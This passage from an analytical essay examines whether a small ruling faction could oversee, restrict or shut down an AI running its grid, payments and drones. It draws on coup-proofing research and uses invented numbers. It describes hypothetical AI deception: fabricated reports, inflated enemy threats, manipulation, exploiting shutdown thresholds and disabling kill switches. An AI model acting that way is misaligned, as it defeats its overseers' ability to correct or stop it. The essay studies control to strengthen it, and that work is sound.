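Even a large and loyal staff can only check what it can see. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop in which somebody senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the result. Sensing can fail because the information is distorted, arrives late, lacks detail or stops coming.

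In the example, the AI is part of every step. If the forty order it to restore power to a port, the AI sends the instructions and reports that the power is back. The forty then see lit streets on the camera feeds and open shops in the payment records. A lying AI could fabricate the report, the feeds and the records, so the forty can't find out whether the port has power by comparing them.

They could lose control in this sense even if the AI were loyal. If faulty meters gave the AI the wrong figures, it would honestly report that the port had power, and the forty would go on making decisions for a city without power. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption by AI can cause people to lose control even when the AI hasn't gained it.

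A ruler might reply that officials have always told dictators what they want to hear, and that an honest AI could easily be more accurate than a frightened minister. It could also handle far more information. Harari told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that the Soviet Union failed partly because people at the centre couldn't process information fast enough, and that AI might remove this weakness. So the forty may know more about their country than any dictator before them, as long as their AI is loyal.

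A dictator with a hundred officials hears from people who want different things. If the interior minister lies about the harvest, the agriculture minister may be glad to expose the lie. A faction of forty that has replaced both ministers with one AI loses the rivalry that might have revealed the truth. With fewer people involved, bad news is also less likely to reach the faction by accident.

The most useful remedy is to check a random sample of the AI's reports in person. Suppose the AI files 1,000 reports a day and falsifies ten of them. Each day, four of the group's forty members use dice to choose eight reports between them, then visit the places concerned. They have about an 8% chance of checking a false report on any one day, and a 91% chance of doing so within a month. This would take only a tenth of the group, and nobody would need to understand how the AI works. But if the AI falsifies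 just one crucial report, they have only a 0.8% chance of checking it.

The inspectors would have to travel, communicate and keep records without depending on the AI, and their visits could only check things that people can see. An inspector can easily tell whether a port has power, but would find it much harder to confirm that a foreign army isn't preparing to attack. The AI could falsely warn of such an attack to ask for wider powers over the drones.

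### Are dictatorships easier for an AI to capture?

In the Spotmedia interview, Harari calls dictatorships "far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover than democracies" because their power is concentrated. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, big companies and campaign groups. In a dictatorship, it would have to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual".

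Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has already manipulated the head of government and has an even chance of getting past each of the six other obstacles. In a dictatorship without those obstacles, it has already won. In the democracy, if it has to get past all six and the outcomes are independent, its chance of winning is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

The advantage is smaller if any of those assumptions fails. If the AI needed to get past any four of the six obstacles instead of all of them, it would succeed 34% of the time. The obstacles might also fail together because they all relied on the same AI for research and advice. If there were a 30% chance of that, the AI's chance of getting past all six would rise from 1.6% to about 31%. That is still much better than having no obstacles, but it means a country can lose most of the protection its institutions provided even while all of them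 remain in place.

Veitch doubts that they provide much in the first place. Veitch argues that governments of both kinds are building AI into their basic functions until neither law nor politics can restrain it, and that democratic institutions already fail to hold large companies to account. This is a useful warning about relying on institutions that exist on paper. But the argument is about AI's growing independence from law in general, and it doesn't compare how often governments of each kind would fall to one.

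Harari's historical evidence is also less decisive than it sounds. Harari notes that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. This is good evidence that autocrats should worry about their subordinates, and an AI that runs the country is a very powerful one. But it is weak evidence about democracies, because imperial Rome had no democratic government to compare the emperors with. Elected governments can also lose their protections from within. Harari cites Russia and Venezuela, where voters gave power to leaders who then wouldn't give it back, and worries that democracy could collapse if bots came to dominate public debate.

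Paranoia could even help a dictator, because a ruler who trusts nobody might refuse to let one AI run the army, the banks and the cameras. Harari advises dictators not to rush to embrace AI, but the forty needed the AI to take power, so they have already ignored that advice. They may be no harder to manipulate than one person, because they all get their information from the same system, and whatever misleads one of them will probably mislead the others.

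The 2026 incidents give some support to Harari's other argument, that democracies are better at correcting mistakes. Companies discovered their agents' behaviour late, but other companies, evaluators, the police and journalists could talk about it openly, and the companies changed their monitoring as a result. The AI involved also had no control over the people who investigated it.

So Harari is probably right about the forty, mainly because they have so few independent people and sources of information. A democracy would become vulnerable in the same way if it handed its courts, ministries and newspapers to one AI, and a dictatorship that kept thousands of human officials would be less vulnerable. The forty could try to regain some protection by letting an independent newspaper reopen, since it might report that the port had no power when the AI claimed otherwise, but it might also report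 how they came to office.

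## Could the faction restrict or stop an AI that runs its infrastructure?

Reviewers and inspectors can tell the forty that something is wrong. To fix it, the forty would have to take powers away from the AI or switch it off, but they depend on it for electricity, money and defence.

To balance a power grid, an AI must be able to change the output of power stations and connect and disconnect lines. The same commands at the wrong moment can black out a city. In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by operating the power companies' own control systems, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, which trains security specialists, and E-ISAC, which shares threat information within the North American electricity industry. The attackers' malicious software helped them get in and delayed the repairs, but it couldn't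 have caused the blackout by itself. An AI with enough access to run the forty's grid can also turn it off, and an AI that flies their drones can aim those drones at the forty's headquarters.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish between affordances (the means an AI has of affecting the world) and permissions (the actions it is authorized to take). For example, an AI might have access to a social media site but permission only to read it. In the running example, the AI has a radio link to each drone's weapons, and a rule allows it to fire them only after a person has signed the order. That rule is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, which the AI may also maintain. Without the radio link, the AI couldn't fire the weapons regardless of the rules, but the forty couldn't use the drones in a war either.

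Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege, the rule described earlier, but concede that it makes an AI less useful. They expect growing economic and strategic pressure to relax it. The forty would feel that pressure the first time something broke. Suppose they let the grid AI change a power station's output by at most 5% without approval. That limit works on an ordinary day, but if a large station fails and the others have to produce 15% more within seconds, it would cause a blackout. Raising the limit to 20% would let the AI deal with the emergency, but it would also let a disloyal AI cause one.

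### Splitting, keys, signatures and delays

The forty could divide the work so that no copy of the AI controls very much. SANS and E-ISAC describe doing this with human operators, with one workstation controlling only the eastern circuit breakers and another only the western ones, so that an intruder at one workstation can reach only half the system. The forty might give each of eight copies of their AI one region to run, which would take few extra staff.

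Isolating the regions from one another would require more equipment and slow the system's responses, because the regions could no longer help one another quickly. Suppose demand in each of eight regions varies unpredictably by about 100 megawatts, independently of the others. Demand across the whole country then varies by 100 × √8, or about 283 megawatts, so connected regions could share a reserve of that size. Isolated regions would each need 100 megawatts, or 800 in all. Separating the drones from the grid and the payments would add much less equipment and delay, since those jobs rarely need to share anything.

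Splitting control among copies of the AI protects best against an accident or a single faulty copy. If all the copies are disloyal, they may act at the same time. The three Ukrainian power companies were separate, but the attackers still hit all of them within 30 minutes of each other.

The faction could also make some actions impossible until a person turns a physical key, connects a part or enters a code that the AI doesn't have. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one key around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If the forty did nothing else, they could staff eight keys. This suits actions that are rare and can wait a few minutes, such as loading ammunition or starting to retrain the AI.

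Requiring two people to approve each action doubles the staff each post needs, so the forty could run only four posts. At two minutes an order, each post could approve at most 720 orders a day. The second approver protects against one who is careless, bribed or colluding with the AI, but helps much less if the AI has misled both with the same false briefing, as with AI watchers that share a flaw.

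A delay doesn't require anyone to be on duty when the AI acts, but it only helps if someone checks the action before it takes effect. The forty could hold large payments overnight with little disruption. But the response to a failed power station can't wait, and delay is dangerous in war too. An enemy drone flying at 50 metres a second covers three kilometres in each minute that two people spend deciding whether to shoot it down. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the speed of war might eventually exceed what humans can manage, though this could take several decades.

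The forty could delay only the AI's more dangerous actions. For example, the AI might be able to ground a drone at once but need two signatures to launch one. That would slow down an attack on the forty while still letting the AI act quickly to prevent an accident. The grid has no equally safe action to exempt, since cutting too much power and supplying too much can both cause a blackout.

All these limits also put the faction at a disadvantage against rivals without them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those that hand more control to AI, and governments to feel similar pressure from other countries. The AI could add to that pressure by asking for more freedom. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it. Even honest requests could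 erode the limits. If the forty start with 40 restrictions and drop one sensible-looking restriction a month, they will have four left after three years. It would be safer to let every extra permission expire after a month unless somebody argues for renewing it.

### When is stopping worth the cost?

Whatever restrictions they choose, the forty will sometimes have to decide whether to shut the AI down without knowing whether it is disloyal. Let p be the probability they give to its being disloyal, L what they would lose if it took over, and C what they would lose by stopping it. To keep the first version simple, assume that a disloyal AI will certainly take over if they leave it running, and that stopping it always works. If they keep it running, their expected loss is p × L. If they stop it, they lose C whether it was disloyal or not. Stopping is therefore worthwhile when

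p × L > C, or p > C / L

The AI should be stopped once suspicion of it passes C / L, the loss from stopping it divided by the loss from a takeover. If a takeover would mean a loss of 100 for everyone, a company that loses 0.5 by withdrawing its model should do so once its suspicion passes 0.5%, while a faction that loses 20 by shutting off its own grid, banks and drones should wait until its suspicion passes 20%.

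But an attempt to stop the AI may fail, particularly if the AI expects it. If the attempt succeeds with probability s, it reduces the expected loss by only p × s × L, so the threshold rises to C / (s × L). The costs in the following table are invented.

| Who is deciding | Cost of stopping | Threshold if stopping always works | Threshold if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% |
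| Faction whose people can run the essentials by hand | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| Faction with little manual fallback | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| Faction that can't survive without the AI | 60 | 60% | Never worth stopping |

If a faction with little manual fallback is 96% sure of its AI after the handover, its 4% doubt is only a fifth of its threshold for stopping the AI, though it would be eight times a company's threshold. If the handover left the forty only 73% sure, their 27% doubt would justify stopping the AI at once, provided they could be confident that the attempt would work. If it had only an even chance of working, they should keep the AI running.

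*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. It means that governments should pay attention and prepare, not that they should shut anything down at 5%. But the forty have to do much of the useful preparation well before their suspicion reaches 20%.

The threshold also gives a disloyal AI some freedom to act. If the AI knows that the forty won't stop it while their suspicion is below 20%, it can do things that raise their suspicion to 15% and expect to keep running. A company's AI would have almost no such freedom if the company followed the formula.

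C also depends on which harms the forty care about. A week without power might kill hospital patients, but a faction that didn't care about them would leave those deaths out of C. It would still count the risk that hungry people would march on its headquarters once its armed drones were grounded. So a ruthless faction might be far more willing to black out a distant province than to ground its drones for an hour.

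### Stopping part of it

The forty can stop the AI in stages. Suppose that, on a scale where a takeover does 100 units of harm, grounding the drones does 3 and would prevent 60% of takeovers by a disloyal AI, while also stopping the grid and the banks does another 17 and would prevent the rest. The forty should ground the drones once their suspicion passes 3 / 60, or 5%, and stop everything else only when it passes 17 / 40, or about 43%. If they could only stop everything at once, the threshold would be 20 / 100, or 20%, so at 15% they would do nothing.

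A partial stop can warn the AI, which may then decide to act before the forty go further. If they regularly grounded the drones for maintenance, the AI would find it harder to tell when a grounding was a precaution.

### The committee in AI 2027

The outcome of the AI 2027 scenario depends on a decision like this. A committee overseeing the leading AI company learns that its best system may be misaligned. The evidence is worrying but not conclusive, and a Chinese rival is close behind. The committee can freeze the system and risk losing its lead, or keep using it and risk a takeover. The scenario has two endings, one in which the committee carries on and the AI eventually takes power, and one in which it slows down and people remain in charge.

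The longer the lead, the less suspicion the committee needs to justify a freeze. Suppose that losing the race would do the committee 50 units of harm, half as much as a takeover. If a freeze creates a 30% chance of losing, its expected harm is 15, and the committee should wait for 15% suspicion. If the lead is long enough that a freeze creates only a 2% chance of losing, the expected harm is 1, and 1% suspicion is enough. At 10% suspicion, a committee with the long lead should therefore freeze the AI, while one with the short lead should keep it running. Members who disagree about the size of the lead over China may vote differently even if they agree about the AI.

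The committee is still better placed to freeze its AI than the forty are. It can go back to an earlier model to keep the company running, and the country's engineers and officials keep working while it investigates. If the forty freeze their AI, they also have to find another way to run the infrastructure it operated.

The forty's cheapest fallback might be an older model, since it needs no line crews. They could keep one on disconnected machines and train it to run a basic version of the grid. It might share the newer model's hidden goals, and its knowledge of the equipment would slowly go out of date, but it could make stopping the newer model much less disruptive. People would have to provide the rest of the fallback.

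### Restoring power by hand

The best-known test of manual fallback on a power grid followed the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine. The attackers disconnected 30 substations at Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies hit, at about 3.30 p.m., and about 80,000 customers lost power. They also damaged the computers staff would normally have used to restore it and flooded call centres so that customers couldn't report the outage. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that operators disconnected the infected workstations and servers from the grid and switched to manual operation. Field staff went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all its customers by 6.56 p.m., and SANS ICS, the industrial security team at SANS, found that service was back everywhere within three to six hours.

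This recovery is an encouraging sign that people could take a grid away from the AI that runs it. The crews restored power without having to understand the malicious software or get their computers working first. They needed staff who knew the substations, breakers that a person could operate, and some way to coordinate. They also needed a working supply to reconnect to, which they had because the attack hit only regional distribution. SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack's effect on the Ukrainian power system as low.

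The companies restored power, but a US government report published two months later found that they were still running their networks under constraints. The attackers had damaged some field devices beyond repair, and SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to work out how many spares they would need. SANS ICS warns that companies more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

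By a rough calculation, the forty could reconnect about 2% of their country's electricity customers in six hours, the time the slower Ukrainian recoveries took. This assumes that the country has eight million customers and, like the affected part of Kyivoblenergo's network, one substation for roughly every 2,700 of them, or about 3,000 substations. It also assumes that a crew of two can restart three substations in six hours. Restarting them all in that time would take 1,000 crews, or 2,000 people. The forty could form 20 crews and restart 60 substations. They would need another 12 days of nonstop work to restart the rest.

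Even this assumes that the power stations keep running. If they shut down too, engineers would have to restart some of them without outside power and then bring the grid back piece by piece, keeping supply matched to demand. That takes more skill than closing a breaker, and the forty have few engineers.

Practice could save a lot of time. SANS and E-ISAC say that rehearsing how to cut off remote access and isolate suspicious machines is critical. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that thorough emergency protocols could reduce the damage when AI embedded in essential services fails. The forty might switch one region to manual operation for a day each month. They would learn which breakers had rusted and which crews didn't turn up, and each drill would disrupt much less than a national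 shutdown.

If such a programme reduced the loss caused by stopping the AI from 20 to 5, it would be most valuable when the forty were moderately suspicious. At 15% suspicion, a faction with no fallback keeps the AI running and expects to lose 15, while one with a good fallback stops it and loses 5. At 4%, neither faction stops the AI, and the fallback looks like a waste of money. A faction trying to save money would probably cut the programme when suspicion was that low.

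### Will armies come to depend on AI?

Cotra forecasts that every military will eventually depend wholly on AI, because defenders need the technology their attackers use. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws before someone else's AI exploits them. By the same reasoning, a country facing fast, intelligent drones will need AI to stop them. Cotra adds that if one company gets far enough ahead, people might have to rely on its AI to protect them from that same AI. If they then stopped it, they would have no defence against anyone else's AI.

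In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks armed forces are unlikely to hand over that much. The US military has more than two million troops, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and about 750 bases abroad. Its equipment is generally under physical guard, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. Steckler writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. Most drones that the military calls AI-enabled still have human pilots, and people have to switch the drones on or load them onto catapults.

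Replacing all this would be slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. In a longer study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Steckler found that a total war with a comparable enemy would reduce most, but not all, of the barriers to military AI. Even with money and urgency, a military can't instantly produce components or make thousands of new systems work together.

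The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because Cotra describes where competition leads, while Steckler mainly shows that getting there could take a long time. If an army replaced 3% of its remaining human-operated equipment with AI-run equipment each year, it would take about 23 years to replace half. At 10% a year, it would take less than seven. Rapid progress in AI could speed up design and manufacturing, so the history of horses and floppy disks may be a poor guide to the 2030s. Still, Steckler gives good reasons to expect that for some years large armies will have plenty of equipment that works without AI.

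This helps the forty less than it helps other people who fear an AI takeover, because a tank that works offline needs a crew. The forty used AI to seize power partly so that they wouldn't need soldiers' consent, and crews who could fight the AI could also arrest them. A faction that fears its own soldiers therefore has a reason to scrap old tanks faster than any normal army would, which would make Cotra's forecast come true early in its own country.

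Offline equipment is also little protection against persuasion. In one takeover route Steckler considers, an AI uses threats or persuasion to get leaders to order their forces to stand down. In the example, the AI may not need to persuade anybody if orders reach the barracks through a network it runs, because a tank crew that is ready to fight can still be stuck in its base waiting for a call.

### How the fallback wears away

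The need for soldiers, officials and workers has also affected how governments treat their people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have had reason to provide schools, extend political rights and avoid the worst abuses because they depend on their citizens' labour and taxes. States that live mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Any state could become less responsive for the same reason if AI produced most of its income and guarded its government.

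A ruling faction may want AI mainly so that it can depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", don't build up their own power bases as human officials do. But the faction doesn't know whether its AI is successfully controlled, and each job it gives to the AI makes it more dependent on the AI, because fewer people are left who could do that job during a shutdown.

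The skills may disappear before the jobs do. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in training for work they think AI will soon take over. If the country starts with 3,000 line workers, loses 8% of them a year and trains no replacements, it will have about 1,980 after five years. That is slightly fewer than the 2,000 it needs to restart the substations, even though nobody dismissed any line workers or decided to give up manual control.

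The stopping threshold rises as this happens. The next table shows an invented history in which the forty keep finding small reasons to distrust their AI while becoming more dependent on it.

| Year | Cost of stopping | Suspicion needed to stop | Actual suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 12 | 12% | 8% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% | 15% |
| 8 | 45 | 45% | 35% |

The forty's suspicion rises nearly twelvefold but never reaches the threshold for stopping the AI, so each decision to continue is correct by the formula. In year 1, a suspicion of 35% would have been seven times the threshold. Their mistake was letting a shutdown become more harmful, which raised the threshold. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful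 oversight. By year 8 the forty are close to passive loss, even if the AI has been loyal throughout.

The forty's dependence on AI wouldn't necessarily keep growing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account, points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. A war, a shortage of chips or a serious accident could halt that progress. The forty could also limit the disruption from stopping the AI by refusing to automate any service until they had shown that people could still run a basic version of it.

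### What would make a shutdown threat believable?

If the AI weighs consequences, the faction may be able to influence it by threatening to switch it off. The threat works only if the AI believes the faction could carry it out and survive afterwards. Because the AI handles the grid, the payments and the cameras, it will know more than most people about whether the faction could.

The faction would first need to keep control of the electricity supply to the data centres, through switches that work by hand and backup generators that people can reach and disable. The AI is harder to stop if it runs at more sites. If each team has an independent 90% chance of shutting down its data centre in time, three teams all succeed 73% of the time, but ten all succeed only 35% of the time. If one surviving site were enough for the AI to carry on, and stopping the AI did the faction a fifth as much harm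 as a takeover, the faction should act at a 27% chance that the AI is disloyal with three sites, but wait for a 57% chance with ten. Concentrating the AI in a few places makes it easier to stop, but also easier for a foreign enemy to bomb. The faction couldn't reach copies that run abroad.

The drones should depend on something that only people can supply. Today's drones need crews to launch them, and the forty could keep it that way by storing ammunition and batteries separately and having people load them. If the country has nuclear weapons, the AI should have no part in launching them. Stix and colleagues would reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers it very unlikely that any leader would hand over the decision to launch. That may be true of most leaders, but it may not be true of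 the forty, who have already given an AI their army.

The faction would also need vehicles and weapons that work offline, because a team sent to switch off a data centre may have to fight its way in. The team would need radios or couriers, since a stop order sent over the AI's network may never arrive. Everyone involved would expect to be paid during the shutdown, so someone would have to keep cash and a paper list of the people to pay.

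A possible staffing plan, again with invented numbers, uses the earlier estimates of ten people for each two-person post and 2,000 for the substations.

| What stays in human hands | What people must be able to do without the AI | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply to three data centres | Cut it at any hour | 30 |
| Ammunition and batteries at five drone bases | Refuse to load them | 50 |
| Substations, spare parts and paper diagrams | Restart the grid by hand | 2,000 |
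| Offline vehicles and weapons | Reach and hold the data centres | 500 |
| Radios, couriers and cash | Pass on orders and pay people | 100 |

The plan's total is 2,680 people, or 67 for each member of the faction, not counting the staff who would run the power stations, banks and ports. A richer or more ruthless group could manage with fewer by supplying only the capital and letting most of the country lose power, but forty people would hardly be enough.

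Employing these people wouldn't be enough, because the AI could see from the records that nobody had touched a breaker in three years. The threat becomes believable when the forty regularly carry out small parts of it, such as turning off one data centre on a date chosen by dice, running a province by hand until morning and then turning the AI back on. A loyal AI loses nothing important in such a drill, but a disloyal one learns that the forty can stop it and may decide to act before they improve.

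Most of the 2,680 could hurt the forty only by refusing to work. The 580 who control the data centre switches, the ammunition and the offline weapons could also seize power, because any group strong enough to take the country back from the AI could also take it from the forty.

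## Have rulers kept guards stronger than themselves in check?

The forty would face one of the oldest problems in politics with those 580 people. Guards strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow the ruler, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The forty have the same problem with their AI. Earlier rulers tried many ways to keep human guards in check, and some closely resemble the control methods of AI companies.

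Rulers have often failed to keep such guards in check. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Coups account for nearly 9% of all changes of leader between 1919 and 2004, including lawful ones.

Leaders who depend on fellow officers seem especially likely to be ousted. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) found that leaders of military dictatorships lost office at a rate of about 16% to 20% a year, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, compared with about 5% for monarchs. At 18% a year, a leader has a 37% chance of lasting five years, and at 5% a 77% chance. Not all of these leaders were removed by their own guards, but losing office was dangerous however it happened. Of the dictators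 who had ruled mainly through personal power, 69% were exiled, imprisoned or killed.

### When an enemy keeps the army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account of the dilemma leaves out the state's enemies, whom an army still has to deal with after overthrowing its ruler. For example, when Mali's army removed the president in March 2012, the country still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight.

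A coup is worth less to a general if the enemy is likely to defeat the army afterward. Suppose that ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, staying loyal is worth 0.4, and death or prison is worth 0, and that a coup has an 80% chance of success. If the army would have a 90% chance of surviving the enemy after a successful coup, the coup is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and the general rebels. If that chance is only 30%, the coup is worth 0.24, and the general stays loyal.

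That version makes the enemy look too useful to the ruler, because a loyal general has to survive the same enemy. In the full model, the general also pays a fixed cost for attempting a coup, whatever happens afterwards. If s is the chance of surviving the enemy, q the chance that the coup succeeds, b the value of loyalty and c the cost of the attempt, the general rebels when

s × q − c > s × b, or s × (q − b) > c

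With a cost of 0.2 and the other figures unchanged, the general's choices look like this.

| Chance of surviving the enemy | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no enemy) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The general now stays loyal only if the enemy has at least an even chance of winning. Without the fixed cost, a stronger enemy would reduce both values in the same proportion, so a general who would rebel in peacetime would rebel in wartime too.

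In the top row, no enemy is left, and the general does best by rebelling. The forty could reach that row quite soon if their AI is far enough ahead to defeat every foreign rival. Their AI would then be most dangerous to them just after it had defeated those rivals.

An AI might also rebel in the lower rows, because it could lose very little by attempting a coup. It has no friends who could die in the fighting, and it can carry on if one copy survives. If its loss from trying were 0.02 instead of 0.2, a disloyal AI would stay obedient only if the enemy had at least a 95% chance of destroying it, and an enemy that strong would also threaten the forty.

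The model also assumes that every general wants to rule. That fairly describes a misaligned AI that wants power, but an AI that really shares the forty's goals doesn't need an enemy to keep it loyal.

There is some evidence from human armies that an external enemy makes coups less likely. McMahon and Slantchev cite research that found fewer coups during wars and crises, and they note that Saddam Hussein loosened his controls on the Iraqi army while it was fighting Iran for the survival of the state. But an enemy evidently doesn't protect a ruler very reliably, since Syria had at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970 with a hostile Israel next door.

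### A guard who knows more about the enemy

McMahon and Slantchev argue that the remaining coups happen because generals usually know more about the enemy than rulers do. In their model, a ruler who knows exactly how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup by choosing the right size of army, although the army may then be too weak to win. A ruler who has to guess can choose the wrong size in two ways.

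In the example used for the paper's graphs, an army of strength A beats an opponent of strength B with probability A / (A + B), and the ruler's own bodyguard has a strength of 1. The general gains 0.25 from loyalty and loses 0.3 by attempting a coup. The enemy has a strength of either 1 or 4, and only the general knows which.

| Army's strength | If the enemy is weak | If the enemy is strong |
|---|---|---|
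| Just under 2.2 | Stays loyal, wins 69% of the time | Stays loyal, wins 35% of the time |
| 4 | Attempts a coup, which succeeds 80% of the time | Stays loyal, wins 50% of the time |

A ruler who expects a weak enemy chooses the smaller army, which never rebels but will probably lose if the enemy is strong. One who expects a strong enemy chooses an army close in size to the larger one and faces a coup if the enemy turns out to be weak.

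The general's advantage comes from specialising in threats. The forty's AI has a much bigger advantage, since most of what the forty know about foreign armies comes from it. To get more drones, it could describe a weak enemy as a strong one, and the forty would end up in the bottom left of the table by following its advice. A few human spies who reported on paper would help the forty, even if they were much worse at the job than the AI.

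### Guards who stand aside

A guard can also bring down a ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators have to fear both that the army will stage a coup and that it will decline to put down an uprising. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to take risks for the old ruler. In Paine's account, this reluctance worries dictators more than the danger of a coup. Only a radical movement that threatens everybody at the top of the regime makes a competent army loyal.

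In January 2011, after weeks of protests, Tunisia's dictator Zine Ben Ali fled the country. Geddes and colleagues note that after he left, military and civilian elites who had supported him cooperated to move Tunisia towards democracy.

The same choice might face the AI if crowds marched on the forty's headquarters. Suppose the AI values everything it has now at 100. If it defends the forty, they survive 90% of the time, but lost drones and damaged data centres reduce what it has by 10. If it stands aside, they survive 50% of the time. A new government would still need somebody to run the grid, so the AI might expect to keep 90 of its 100 under new rulers. Defending the forty is then worth 89 to the AI, and standing aside is worth 95. If the new government would delete the AI instead, defending the forty is worth 80 and standing aside is worth 50, so the AI fights.

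The forty would therefore be safer if their opponents swore to destroy the AI than if an opposition leader promised to keep it. They could try to make the AI's survival depend on theirs, perhaps with a device that shuts down the data centres unless one of the forty sends a signal every day. But the AI might disable the device or move elsewhere, and a missed signal could black out the country by mistake.

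None of the control methods described earlier deals well with this, because they are meant to catch or prevent harmful actions. An AI that intends only to be slow on one particular afternoon does nothing the monitors could flag until then.

### Sharing power with the guard

Authoritarian regimes founded by rebels have had a better record in Africa. Using data from 1960 to 2017, Meng and Paine found in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that these regimes broke down less often than other authoritarian regimes and had fewer coups. During a long war, a rebel leader has to give commanders real authority to win battles. After victory, their history of dealing with one another makes their promises believable. Rebel regimes were more likely to appoint a minister of defence, usually a senior figure from the rebellion, and they replaced the old state's army with their own.

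The forty and their AI also came to power together. But the rebels depended on one another for years, with losses on both sides, while a seizure of power using AI might take only a week, and the AI might lose very little. As with the handover, a patient but disloyal AI would have behaved as well as a loyal one.

A second difficulty comes from what sharing power means. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2022) distinguishes it from handing out benefits. A ruler shares power only if the other side gains some way to make the ruler worse off for breaking the deal. Saudi citizens receive well-paid government jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no way to constrain the king, so he is only handing out benefits.

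By that test, the forty may not be the rulers. The AI supplies them with electricity, money and protection. If they have no way to punish it for stopping, they are in much the same position as the citizens with the government jobs.

The forty could offer the AI a bargain, for instance never to retrain it as long as it obeys them. The AI could believe this promise because it has the drones to enforce it. The forty would have no comparable way to enforce the AI's half of the deal unless they kept the hand-operated switches and ammunition crews described earlier. Meng and colleagues also warn that arms that let a partner defend its share also let it seize the rest. A dictator takes that risk when appointing a defence minister, and the forty had already taken it by giving the AI the drones before making any bargain.

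### Setting guards against each other

Many rulers divide their armed forces so that a presidential guard or militarised police force can stop the army from seizing power. This practice, called counterbalancing, closely resembles dividing an AI's permissions.

*6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021), an interview about the book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, describes the best evidence on whether counterbalancing works. De Bruin compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, combined them with case studies, and found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. But De Bruin's earlier article, *Preventing Coups d'état*, found no reduction in the number of attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

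Suppose the army attempts a coup in 4% of years and succeeds half the time, which is close to the real success rate. The ruler then falls in 2% of years. A rival force that halves the success rate lowers this to 1%. But if attempts triple to 12% in the first year, the risk that year is 3%. The ruler's cumulative risk is then about the same after two years as it would be without the rival force, and lower from the third year.

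The jump in coup attempts may have another cause, since rulers who already expect a coup may be the ones who create new forces. De Bruin acknowledges this, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. New militias and intelligence services were associated with more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no clear effect.

De Bruin also closely studied 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, to find out why counterbalancing works. Plotters in a divided force find it harder to coordinate, but a more important reason was that members of the rival forces fought back. Over time a presidential guard develops interests of its own, and its officers expect a new regime led by the army to demote them or disband the guard.

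Copies of one AI probably have no such reason to resist. Even if the forty gave eight copies a region each, a copy in the east would lose nothing by letting a copy in the west take over, provided they wanted the same things. A second company's AI might want different things and so have more reason to resist.

The 580 armed guards may be the best check on the AI. They could stop it by cutting its power or refusing to load its drones, and it could stop them by grounding their transport or attacking them. Each also has a reason to fear rule by the other. The guards would expect the AI to dismiss them, or worse, once it had enough robots, and the AI would expect the guards to retrain it.

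As a rough guess, a disloyal AI might succeed 80% of the time if the guards stood aside and 40% of the time if they resisted. If there is a 70% chance that they resist, its overall chance of success falls to 52%. The AI could try to win the guards over by promising to keep them in comfortable jobs. They would be foolish to believe it, since nothing would hold the AI to its promise once it no longer needed them, but they might believe it anyway.

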